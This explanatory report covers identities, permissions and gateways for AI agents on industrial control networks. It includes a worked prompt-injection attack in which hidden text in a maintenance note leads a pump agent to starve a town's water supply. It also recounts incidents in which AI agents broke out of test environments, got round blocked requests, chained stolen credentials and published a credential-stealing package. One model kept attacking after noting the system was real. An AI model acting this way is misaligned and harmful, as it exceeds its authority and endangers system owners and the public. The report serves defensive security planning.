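# Securing AI agents on industrial networks: identities, permissions, tool registries and bills of materials

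## Industrial control systems and the AI agents connected to them

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, computers and networks that runs a physical process, such as water treatment, power generation, refining or manufacturing. It is a form of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Information technology (IT) covers the same organisation's office computers, mail servers and databases. Suppliers and plant owners are now connecting AI agents to OT. An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions the agent can call, such as reading a sensor history or requesting a new pump speed. Most of these agents read data and advise people, but a few already move valves. Securing an agent means deciding how it proves its identity, what it may do and which tools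 it can reach, and recording which components it contains.

### From the sensor to the business network

An industrial control system might keep the flow from a pump steady. A flow meter in the pipe sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and speeds the pump up or slows it down. It repeats this automatically, often many times a second. An operator in the control room watches the flow on a screen called the human-machine interface (HMI) and enters a new setpoint when conditions change.

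A supervisory system gathers readings from many controllers. A water network spread over a district usually uses a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, while a refinery more often uses a distributed control system (DCS). A database called the historian stores the readings for years, and the business network uses them for planning maintenance and ordering chemicals. Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate control system that brings the process to a safe state when the process crosses a limit.

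Engineers commonly sort these systems with the Purdue model, whose levels run from 0, at the machinery, to 5, in the corporate offices. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. The third column gives examples from a water works.

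| Purdue level | Equipment | In a water works | Uses of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Flow meter, valve, pump motor | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | PLC that holds a pump's speed | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies or balancing loads |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, HMIs | Control-room screen for the pump hall | Early signs of equipment faults, with alerts to operators |
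| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Store of pump and water-quality readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | IT systems for business processes | Work orders, purchasing, billing | AI agents and language models for workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots, typically belong at levels 4 and 5 in this scheme, where they may work on data that the owner has exported from the OT network. Predictive machine-learning models typically belong at levels 0 to 3. The agencies are describing common practice, and an LLM could also be placed at a lower level. Distance from the machinery matters because, in a well-separated network, a request from level 4 has to cross several boundaries before it reaches a PLC, and the owner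 can place a check at each one.

### Why a plant network is not an office network

Industrial plant owners plan in decades. Seoul began replacing the intake wells and sedimentation basins of its Gwangam purification plant in July 2026, after 47 years of service, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul to invest $434.3 mil. to overhaul aging tap water system* (2026). Controllers wear out sooner than such civil works, but owners put off replacing them because a controller has to fit the works around it and replacing one can mean stopping the process it runs. CISA and its partners warn that many OT sites rely on older equipment that lacks standard data formats and computing capacity, which complicates any connection to AI. Some of that equipment also uses protocols that carry no proof of who sent a command.

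Outages also do more harm. A town still needs water during a software update, and staff may not be able to run the plant by hand for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. This figure is third-hand. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition cited it in a November 2026 report, which The IT Nerd (2026) summarised in *New report urges stronger OT security*. The figure also reflects what respondents believe about their sites, and a real two-day drill might prove them wrong.

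Errors in industrial control systems can have physical effects that nobody can reverse. An administrator can usually restore a wrong database entry from a backup, but nobody can restore a pump that has run dry or recall overdosed water once households have drunk it. CISA and its partners therefore use "safety" only for functional safety, the prevention of harm to people and property, and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. Security measures can interfere with safety because control processes have strict deadlines, which vary by sector. A check that adds a tolerable two-second delay to an office login might make a control command useless.

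### What an agent adds to fixed automation

A PLC program consists of rules that an engineer wrote in advance, such as "start the second pump when the tank level falls below two metres". The same inputs and stored state always give the same output. The engineer can test the rule before the pump runs, and anyone who reads the program afterwards can work out why the pump started.

An AI agent is given a goal and chooses its own steps, with no sequence written in advance by an engineer. Asked why a pump is using more power than last month, it might fetch the pump's vibration history, read the result, and then search the maintenance log. It continues until it judges the task finished and drafts a work order or requests a lower speed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), distinguishes agentic systems from ordinary LLM systems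 by their ability to accomplish underspecified objectives, act autonomously, follow goals and make long-term plans. Some can also create further agents to handle parts of a task.

This flexibility makes agents useful but harder to test. Engineers usually build some randomness into an LLM's output, as CISA and its partners point out, so the same request can produce different answers. An owner can test many sequences of tool calls before installation, but not all of them.

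CISA and its partners define agents broadly, as software that uses AI and machine-learning models to process data, make decisions and start actions on its own. This definition includes agents without an LLM, such as reinforcement-learning controllers, which learn by trial and error which adjustments earn the best score. Such a controller usually receives and returns numbers. False sensor readings can mislead it, but it has no written instructions to misread. The Australian guidance focuses on agents built around an LLM. The difference between the two kinds matters a good deal for identity and permissions.

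A plant must authenticate and authorize any agent it admits. Authentication establishes who is calling. The agent presents a credential, which is a key, certificate, token or password that proves an identity or carries a permission. Authorization then determines what the agent may do, for example read the historian but never write to a PLC. Access systems already hold many non-human identities, which belong to software or devices, and an agent needs its own so that the records attribute its actions to it. ASD's ACSC and its partners explain that agents authenticate to services and to one another with secret keys or tokens, which attackers can steal if an organization leaves them unchanged, shares them among agents or protects them poorly.

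An agent can pass both identity and permission checks while acting for an attacker. Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The example in the Australian guidance is a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In a plant, the text might be in a contractor's maintenance note. The agent that reads the note still has a genuine credential and its ordinary permissions, so the access system detects nothing wrong.

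### Agents in plants in 2025 and 2026

Suppliers use "autonomous" for anything from a forecast on a screen to direct control of a valve, and nearly all published figures come from companies that make or bought the system. It helps to distinguish between systems that are running, on sale, on trial and only announced.

The clearest case of direct control is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. On 29 October 2025 Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, reported that several AI agents were controlling acid gas removal there. This stage uses an amine solution to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas, then regenerates the solution with steam for reuse. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant and evaluated their reliability before introducing them in three phases. It also connected them to its existing production control system so that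 the plant's own safety functions would apply. Yokogawa reports initial savings of 10 to 15% in amine and steam and around 5% in power, with much less manual intervention, but says a detailed evaluation is still under way. The deployment is good evidence that an AI agent can run an industrial process, but because these agents are reinforcement-learning controllers, it doesn't show how an LLM would behave in the same role.

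K-water, South Korea's public water corporation, has the longest record in water supply, having completed a pilot at its Hwaseong plant in April 2022. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes how sensors measure the quantity and quality of the water, the SCADA system collects the readings, a model trained on three years of data calculates control values, and the AI operates equipment, for instance by switching pumps on or off. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's notes on the plant give its capacity as 260,000 cubic metres a day and its staff as 25, and describe human involvement in the chemical dosing rates as minimal. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), whose leaders visited Hwaseong, also reports that AI runs the major treatment processes there, including the inlet valves. The pilot and its expansion to other plants had a budget of $34.6 million for 2020 to 2024, according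 to K-water (2025).

The benefits are harder to establish. K-water claims cuts of more than 4% in chemical costs and more than 5% in electricity costs. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, gives reductions of 14% in chemical use and 10% in power consumption. Both sets of figures could be right, since one measures cost and the other consumption, but the second also includes a "carbon reduction rate" of 117%, which makes sense only as a share of some target.

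It is also unclear how far the other plants have followed Hwaseong. *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS 'Runway'* (2026), an announcement from the South Korean AI supplier MakinaRocks, reports that 44 K-water plants have autonomous AI systems. It also says that operators have struggled to understand the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations, which has limited their trust in it and their use of it. If operators can decline a recommendation, a person is presumably still making the decisions at some of those plants.

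Two products on sale bring agents or language models close to industrial controls without letting them operate the equipment directly. One is the Eigen Engineering Agent, which Siemens (2026) released on 20 April 2026. It writes PLC code, builds operator screens and configures devices within TIA Portal, Siemens' engineering software, which has more than 600,000 users. More than 100 companies in 19 countries tried the agent before its release. Siemens says it completes work two to five times faster than manual methods, but does not describe how it measured this. The agent produces a program that keeps running at level 1 after the agent has finished, so a mistake or an attacker's addition could reach the machinery without the agent sending a live command.

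The other product is Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reported in April that it uses language models to analyse plant data in real time and warn operators of trouble. The operators still decide what to do. During trials at Chevron and TotalEnergies, the warnings came 5 to 10 minutes ahead of alarms on average. Honeywell (2025) announced the TotalEnergies trial, at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, in November 2025. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reported that the trial covered a delayed coking unit, which cracks heavy oil residue with heat, and that early results included five forecasts of potential events, about 12 minutes ahead on average. Five is a small number, and the value of the forecasts also depends on how many false warnings the operators received.

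Honeywell's trial with Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, goes further. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), a notice of 7 January, reports a completed proof of concept in a live production environment at the Ruwais site. The potential gains listed include up to 20% more efficiency and up to 15% lower operating costs. In June Honeywell (2026) introduced the platform behind the trial, Experion Cognition, as a system of agents that act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal conditions, and promised commercial availability in the third quarter of 2026. The head of its process automation business said that the platform "brings autonomous control rooms into production", but according to the same release, Borouge still plans to demonstrate the potential further and assess whether to scale up.

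Other trials are further from heavy industry. In October 2026, Honeywell Technologies (2026) introduced Forge Cognition, a platform whose agents can run in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode. Operators can override the agents at any time. The release mentions industrial operations, but the pilot sites in Trend's *Honeywell launches Forge Cognition AI platform for building management* are a hotel, a shopping mall, a university and several corporate campuses. *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*, a page by the water technology supplier Xylem, reports that Hampton Roads Sanitation District, which runs 14 wastewater plants in Virginia, has piloted generative AI for power use and chemical dosing and is working with other utilities on an agentic system.

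MakinaRocks and K-water plan to add an LLM that explains the existing AI's recommendations in plain language and searches the manuals. They intend to run it on servers without internet access in K-water's regional offices. Busan Metropolitan City promises an AI purification project at its Myeongjang plant, and one of the project's aims is autonomous operation (*Mayor Park Heong-joon*, press release, 2 April 2026).

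In the systems whose suppliers name the method, the agents that directly control equipment are numerical controllers, and the language models advise or explain. Borouge's system may be an exception, since Honeywell describes it only as a combination of AI models and Honeywell's own process expertise. Language models are nonetheless moving below levels 4 and 5. The Operations Assistant is part of a plant's DCS network, and K-water's LLM is to have real-time access to operational data.

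### Two guidance documents

No single official document covers LLM agents on plant networks in detail. Two come close from opposite sides.

The first is the guidance behind the Purdue table, which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December 2025. CISA and the Australian centre led the writing, joined by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the national cyber security authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and covers machine learning, LLMs and AI agents in OT. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the particular OT use, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. In its summary, NSA (2025) advises owners to push data out of the OT network to a separate AI system where appropriate and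 to keep a human in the loop for critical decisions. The disclaimer in CISA's document states that the guidance imposes no requirements and that all actions under it are voluntary.

The second is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from May 2026. Six of the nine organisations wrote it: the Australian centre, CISA, the NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British centres. It goes much further into how agents obtain privileges, how attackers impersonate them and how a compromise spreads from one agent to the next. However, it is explicitly about introducing agentic AI into IT environments, and its worked examples concern procurement approvals, customer support tickets and software patches. The Australian centre and its partners still expect critical infrastructure organisations to read it, and advise them to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Drafting a work order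 might qualify, but changing the speed of a pump that supplies a town is much harder to call low-risk.

A plant owner has to adapt IT advice on AI agents to operational technology (OT). Advice on giving each agent its own identity carries over with little change, at least where the equipment can check an identity. Advice on halting a misbehaving agent needs more thought, because a pump keeps running at the last speed it received, whereas a half-finished IT task can often wait to be repaired.

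Newer US guidance has a different focus. In October 2026 the NSA issued advice on zero trust for OT, which means continually verifying every user, device and communication because an intruder may already be inside the network. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes the advice as mainly for owners of national security and defence systems. The same article reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the same technologies. Anyone searching for later US documents needs both terms.

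### An invented water works

An invented water works can show what the advice would mean in practice. It has three pumps, P-101, P-102 and P-103, and each delivers 100 litres a second at 80% speed. Take flow as proportional to speed, so that one percentage point of speed is worth 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 litres a second on each pump. (Real pumps that lift water to a height lose flow faster than this as they slow down.) The town draws 250 litres a second. With all three pumps at the same speed *s*, in per cent, supply matches demand when

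3 × 1.25 × *s* = 250, which gives *s* ≈ 66.7%.

Two agents run there. The first reads sensor histories from the historian and drafts work orders, but cannot change pump speeds. The second may request pump speeds between 60% and 80%, changing each pump's speed by at most 5 percentage points in any 10 minutes, and the PLCs drive the pumps.

| Pumps running | Speed of each | Total flow (litres a second) | Against demand of 250 |
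|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 225 | 25 short |
| 3 | 66.7% | 250 | balanced |
| 3 | 80% | 300 | 50 over |
| 2 | 80% | 200 | 50 short |

The rate limit caps how fast the second agent can disturb the supply. If it moves all three pumps by 5 points in the same direction, the most it can do in 10 minutes, total flow changes by 3 × 5 × 1.25 = 18.75 litres a second, or 7.5% of demand. If one pump fails, the other two would have to run at 100% to meet demand. The speed range doesn't allow the agent to request that, so an operator has to step in. The agent can still do some harm within these limits. It could lower all three pumps from the balanced speed of 66.7% to 60% in two steps, 10 minutes apart, and leave the town 25 litres a second short.

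## How an agent's access turns into harm

The pump agent at the water works can leave the town 25 litres a second short without breaking any of its limits. This could happen in several ways, and a control that stops one often does not stop another. An attacker might plant text that redirects the agent, or the agent might misread its task. It might exceed its authority because its task is otherwise blocked. A thief might use its credentials. An agent on an engineer's laptop might also act through a session that the engineer has left open.

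Most of the evidence comes from three disclosures in 2026. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It also told the Australian government that one of its agents had got into a Medicare statistics portal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that its models had breached three organisations during security tests. These accounts involve cloud servers, databases and websites, not industrial control systems. They show what agents can do with access but can't be used to estimate how often industrial plants are harmed.

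### Text that redirects an agent

A prompt injection works only if the attacker can put text where the agent will read it and the agent has permissions the attacker lacks. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that an unauthorized person tricks into using its authority.

In an office example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an agent handles purchasing and has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and, with carefully worded requests, gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection. In another of their examples, which involves no break-in, a malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow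 it.

Suppose a contractor at the water works is allowed to file maintenance notes but not to change pump speeds, and the pump agent is built on an LLM and checks open work orders before it chooses speeds.

1. The contractor files a note about the bearings on P-102. Below the genuine findings, in white text on a white background, is an instruction to hold all three pumps at 60% until further notice.
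2. The agent that drafts work orders reads the note and copies the instruction into a work order. It cannot change pump speeds, but the attack doesn't require it to.
3. The pump agent reads the work order, takes the instruction for a maintenance restriction, and lowers all three pumps to 60% in two steps.
4. The PLCs accept both changes, because they come from the right agent and respect its speed range and rate limit.

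The town is now short of 90,000 litres of water an hour (25 litres a second × 3,600 seconds), and its storage tanks drain until someone notices. The contractor has changed the speed of three pumps through two agents, neither of which exceeded its permissions. Those permissions also limit how much control the contractor gains. Because the limits are enforced outside the agent, no wording in the note could lower a pump's speed to 40%.

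Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, but an agent has to follow some of the instructions it finds. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool's documentation, which an agent must follow to use the tool. They suggest that a useful instruction differs from a harmful one in where it came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have little reliable information about where text came from, so Christodorescu and colleagues want fixed checks outside the model as well as better training.

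A gateway, which is a server between agents and equipment that checks each request before passing it on, could apply such a check here. It would refuse any combination of speeds that falls short of demand. With the three speeds written as *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, in per cent, the rule is

1.25 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃) ≥ 250, or *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ ≥ 200.

Three pumps at 60% add up to only 180, so the gateway rejects the request without having to determine whether it came from an engineer or from hidden text. The gateway needs a demand figure that the attacker cannot alter. It also needs an upper limit, since three pumps at 80% would pass this rule while delivering 50 litres a second too much.

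### An agent that misreads its task

An agent can also do harm without an attacker if its task is vague and its permissions are broad enough to let it act on a wrong interpretation. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates because they require restarts. At the water works, an agent told to cut the pumps' electricity use could request the obvious but wrong solution of running all three at 60%. The gateway's demand rule would stop this request too.

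Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude entered the real systems of three organisations during tests that its instructions described as a simulation without internet access. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems.

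The models had permission to attack, and nothing in their instructions limited where they could look. They got in by basic means, using weak passwords, services that required no login, and credentials on a debugging page that its owner had left exposed. In the most serious case, a fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude attacked the real company, took credentials for its applications and infrastructure, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

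Misreading explains only part of this. In all four of those runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on. Another model, Mythos 5, wrote early on that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and published the package. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. That seems fair for the internal model, but less so for Opus 4.7.

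Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had specified which systems were in scope. Closing the network connection would have kept them off it whatever they concluded. Similarly, when a plant owner tests an agent on a simulated copy of the plant, telling the agent that the pumps are simulated would not protect the real PLCs if its network also reaches them.

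### An agent that exceeds its authority to finish a task

An agent may understand its task and still use methods that nobody authorized. This requires a persistent agent, a task it cannot complete by permitted means, and a way around the obstacle, such as a software flaw or a publicly exposed password. The agent can end up with far more access than its owner granted.

The agent in the Medicare case used no credentials. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had refused some of its requests and that it had found a way round the blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes a September email from OpenAI to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. In it, OpenAI said the agent had used the portal's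 public reporting page to run its own commands on the server, without a private login. The agent read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or credentials. Because the agent had no account on the portal, Services Australia had no permissions to remove. It could only have repaired the flaw, while OpenAI could have restricted the requests its agent could send.

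Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports a milder case, in which OpenAI agents fetched US Census Bureau data with developer credentials they had found online. The data was public, but this was not the intended way to get it.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how one credential can give access to another. OpenAI's technical report describes agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which was responsible for most of the activity. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. They were supposed to have no internet access and to reach only an internal server that supplied software packages. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

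| Credential | How the agents got it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Shared login for the package server | OpenAI gave it to many research workloads | Software packages, and a place to leave messages for other agents |
| Administrator token for the package server | A flaw in the server let them upgrade the shared login | Control of the server from 26 June to 4 July |
| 14 Hugging Face user credentials | An agent found them in a public dataset | Write access to the Hugging Face platform |
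| Credentials of a Hugging Face production server | A specially made dataset caused the server to disclose its own settings | Rows from private datasets, keys to cloud storage |
| Service token of a compromised server | They read it on the server itself | A further secret, then an administrator's read-only view of a group of servers |
| VPN credentials | They collected them from compromised systems | Code repositories behind Hugging Face's network protections |

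The agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

Nicolas Blank, chief technology officer of the consultancy NBConsult, argues in IT-Online that this was as much a failure of identity and access as a technical one. Someone may approve each of an agent's permissions separately and never consider what the agent could do with all of them together. The table supports his argument, since nearly every step after the escape used a genuine credential. But better credentials alone would not have contained the agents. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research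 workloads on 5 and 6 July, but on 8 July agents began reaching the internet through a different flaw in the same package server.

Narrow permissions did work in one case. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained a production server's temporary credentials, which let it read about that server. When it tried to list other resources and read their secrets, the system blocked it. OpenAI still regards least privilege (giving each user or program only the access its task needs) as vital, but now advises organisations to back every security goal with several independent controls.

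In a plant, the obstacle might be the gateway rejecting the agent's request to run pump P-101 at 85%. A persistent agent could look for another way to reach the pump, such as a password saved on an engineering workstation. If the PLC accepts commands from any machine on its network, the agent needs only a network path to it, with no password or software flaw. So the owner has to block that path as well as the request.

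### A thief with the agent's credentials

Many keys and tokens work for whoever holds a copy. A thief with a copy and a network connection to a system that accepts it can use all the agent's permissions without going through the agent's model. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that this bypasses any guardrails in the model's behaviour. At the water works, a thief with the pump agent's key can request 0% or 100% if the range of 60% to 80% is set only in the agent's instructions, but must stay within that range if the gateway enforces it.

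Software that runs unattended can have its credentials stolen, as happened after Mythos 5 published a package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Hidden code in the package sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic doesn't describe the scanner as an AI agent, but like an agent, it holds credentials while handling material from strangers, and nobody watches each step.

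Short-lived credentials that work only from one machine would make most such thefts far less useful, but they don't help if the thief has the key that signs them. On 19 July, agents running another OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage. They used it to create a new administrator token, which the server accepted. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to leave anything permanent on the server, because they could create new credentials at any time.

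### An agent inside an engineer's session

An engineer logs in from a laptop to the plant's remote access portal, using a password and a code from a phone. The portal then attributes everything the laptop sends in that session to the engineer. An AI agent on the same laptop, perhaps one the engineer installed to summarise log files, may be able to type and click in the same windows. The agent needs no credential of its own, and the phone code doesn't stop it because the engineer has already entered the code.

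The agent gains access to everything the engineer can reach, which is usually much more than an owner would grant to an agent. At the water works, the engineer can rewrite the PLC programs. An agent in the engineer's session isn't limited to the pump agent's speed range, and could remove that limit if it is enforced in the PLCs.

In *AI Agents in OT* (2026), the security vendor Cyolo says that most plants have not formally deployed agents in their OT environments, but argues that they can still have a problem it calls "shadow AI access". It gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, an engineer asks an agent to make a laptop run faster, and the agent deletes large files that look unused. Some of them are archived production records on a shared drive that the engineer's remote session had opened. In the second, a technician cannot connect to an engineering system after a software update.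 She follows an agent's advice to remove the update, which restores the connection but also brings back a serious security flaw. Cyolo sells access controls, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

An attacker can make the situation worse by hijacking the agent on the laptop. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, attacked ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for using websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new vulnerabilities. By combining them with an attack that hijacked the agent, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in. CAISI tested an ordinary web product, but a plant's remote access portal often runs in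 a browser too.

An owner could keep a separate laptop for control system work, with only approved software and no general-purpose agent. Cyolo recommends reducing the engineer's own permissions, dividing the network so that one session cannot reach everything, and being able to end a session immediately. A change to a PLC program could also require confirmation on a second device that the agent cannot operate.

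### What the measured rates mean for a plant

CAISI's complete attack on ChatGPT Agent succeeded about half the time. That rate is not the probability that a plant with an agent will be hijacked, and a rate of 1% wouldn't show that a newer agent is safe.

The test began with an attacker already in position. For a prompt injection to do physical harm in a plant, several things have to happen:

chance of harm = P(the text reaches the agent) × P(the agent obeys it) × P(the request passes the checks) × P(the process suffers)

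Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. A prompt-injection test usually measures the second factor, and CAISI's result also covers getting past some of the product's own protections. The other factors depend on the plant, including who can file a maintenance note, what the gateway refuses and how much water is in the tanks. At the water works, the demand rule brings the third factor close to zero for an instruction to run all the pumps at 60%, no matter how susceptible the model is to prompt injection.

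Attackers also choose their text and can try repeatedly. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can search for the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent. The calculation could understate the danger, because an attacker learns from failures and can reuse wording that works, but it could also overstate it if staff notice the strange notes early and block the sender.

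Rates for agents that go wrong without an attacker are just as hard to transfer. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from the one scenario that used the real company's name, so the rate there was presumably far higher than the average. OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the 898 total, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents strayed mostly when they were stuck. A trial of a plant agent on routine work would miss this, because the agent is most likely to get stuck when a pump has failed or a sensor has stopped responding.

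The instructions and software around the model can matter even more. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym runs. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result. A plant owner who connects the same model to different software, with different instructions, cannot count on the lower rate. The owner would have to test the agent with its actual tools and limits, on equipment that cannot reach the live process, and include tasks the agent cannot complete.

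## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

An access system can tell the pump agent from a thief, a script or an engineer only if the agent has its own identity. A name and a password are not enough, because somebody has to be responsible for the agent, the plant needs proof of which software is using the name, and the credentials have to stop working when the agent's job ends. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend building each agent as a distinct principal (a party that the access system recognises separately) with its own keys or certificates. In a plant, a server or gateway can check these credentials, but many controllers cannot.

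### The registry entry

An agent's identity begins with an entry in the agent registry, the authoritative list of approved agents. The entry for the pump agent at the water works might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Pump-speed agent, water works |
| Owner | A named process engineer, with a named deputy |
| Role | Requests speeds for P-101, P-102 and P-103 |
| Software | Fingerprint of the approved program; name and version of the AI model |
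| Host | One server on the plant network |
| Credentials | Certificate valid for 24 hours, tokens valid for 15 minutes |
| Review date | 31 March 2027 |

Organisations have not settled which of these details belong in the identity. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking industry which metadata is essential, whether it should stay fixed or change with the task, and whether to tie an identity to particular hardware. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, South (2025) wants the identity to include the agent's model, version and capabilities, so that services can match access to risk. At the water works, the owner and role could stay in the registry for months, while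 details of the current task go into a token that lasts for minutes.

The Australian guidance tells operators to refuse any agent or key missing from the registry, and to compare the registry periodically with the agents actually running. This comparison can reveal unregistered agents, which may be forgotten trials or intruders, as well as entries with no running agent, which are spare identities that a thief could use.

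This comparison is easy for two agents but not for a large company. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses, which found 144 non-human identities for every human one. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) gives a ratio of more than 80 to 1. The figures probably differ because the analyses counted different things, and neither figure describes plant networks.

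The refusal rule cannot catch an agent in an engineer's open session, because the access system sees only the engineer's valid credentials.

### Proof of the software, and a certificate

Before the plant issues a credential, it needs evidence that the program asking for it is the approved agent. One way to get this is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for identifying running software. Its reference implementation, SPIRE, issues the identities. Applied to the pump agent, the procedure works like this:

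1. An administrator registers a SPIFFE identity for the agent. It consists of a trust domain, here the water works, and a path such as "agents/pump-speed". The administrator also registers the properties the program must have, including the user account it runs under and the digest of its software package. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the digest.
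2. The agent starts and asks the SPIRE process on its own server for an identity.
3. That process examines the agent from outside, through the operating system, and compares what it finds with the registered properties. Another program on the same server would fail the comparison.
4. If everything matches, SPIRE creates a pair of keys, one private and one public. The SPIRE server signs an X.509 certificate, a standard file that binds an identity to a public key for a fixed period.
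5. The agent receives the certificate and the private key. SPIRE replaces both before they expire.

The agent therefore needs no stored password to get its first credential. ASD's ACSC and its partners likewise want agents to prove that they are running the expected, unmodified code.

This proof may not cover the agent's model. If the pump agent sends its questions to a model on a supplier's servers, the supplier can change the model without changing any digest at the water works. Otsuka and colleagues point out more generally that current methods authenticate the container but not its content, such as the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or its instructions. They describe a proposal to put a digest of the weights into the identity document, so that changing the model would invalidate the identity. A plant could verify that digest for a model on its own servers,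 but it would have to trust the supplier for a cloud model.

### Mutual TLS

The agent uses its certificate to connect to the gateway. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic, normally requires only the server to prove its identity, but mutual TLS requires the client to do so too.

The gateway sends its certificate, and the agent checks that a certificate authority (CA) it trusts has signed it. At the water works, the CA is the SPIRE server. The gateway also uses its private key to sign a record of the messages exchanged so far. The agent checks this signature with the public key in the certificate, which shows that the gateway holds the private key and hasn't just copied a certificate. The agent then sends its own certificate and signature, and the gateway makes the same checks and also compares the agent's identity with the registry. Neither side has to contact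 the CA during the exchange, because each already has a copy of the CA's public key.

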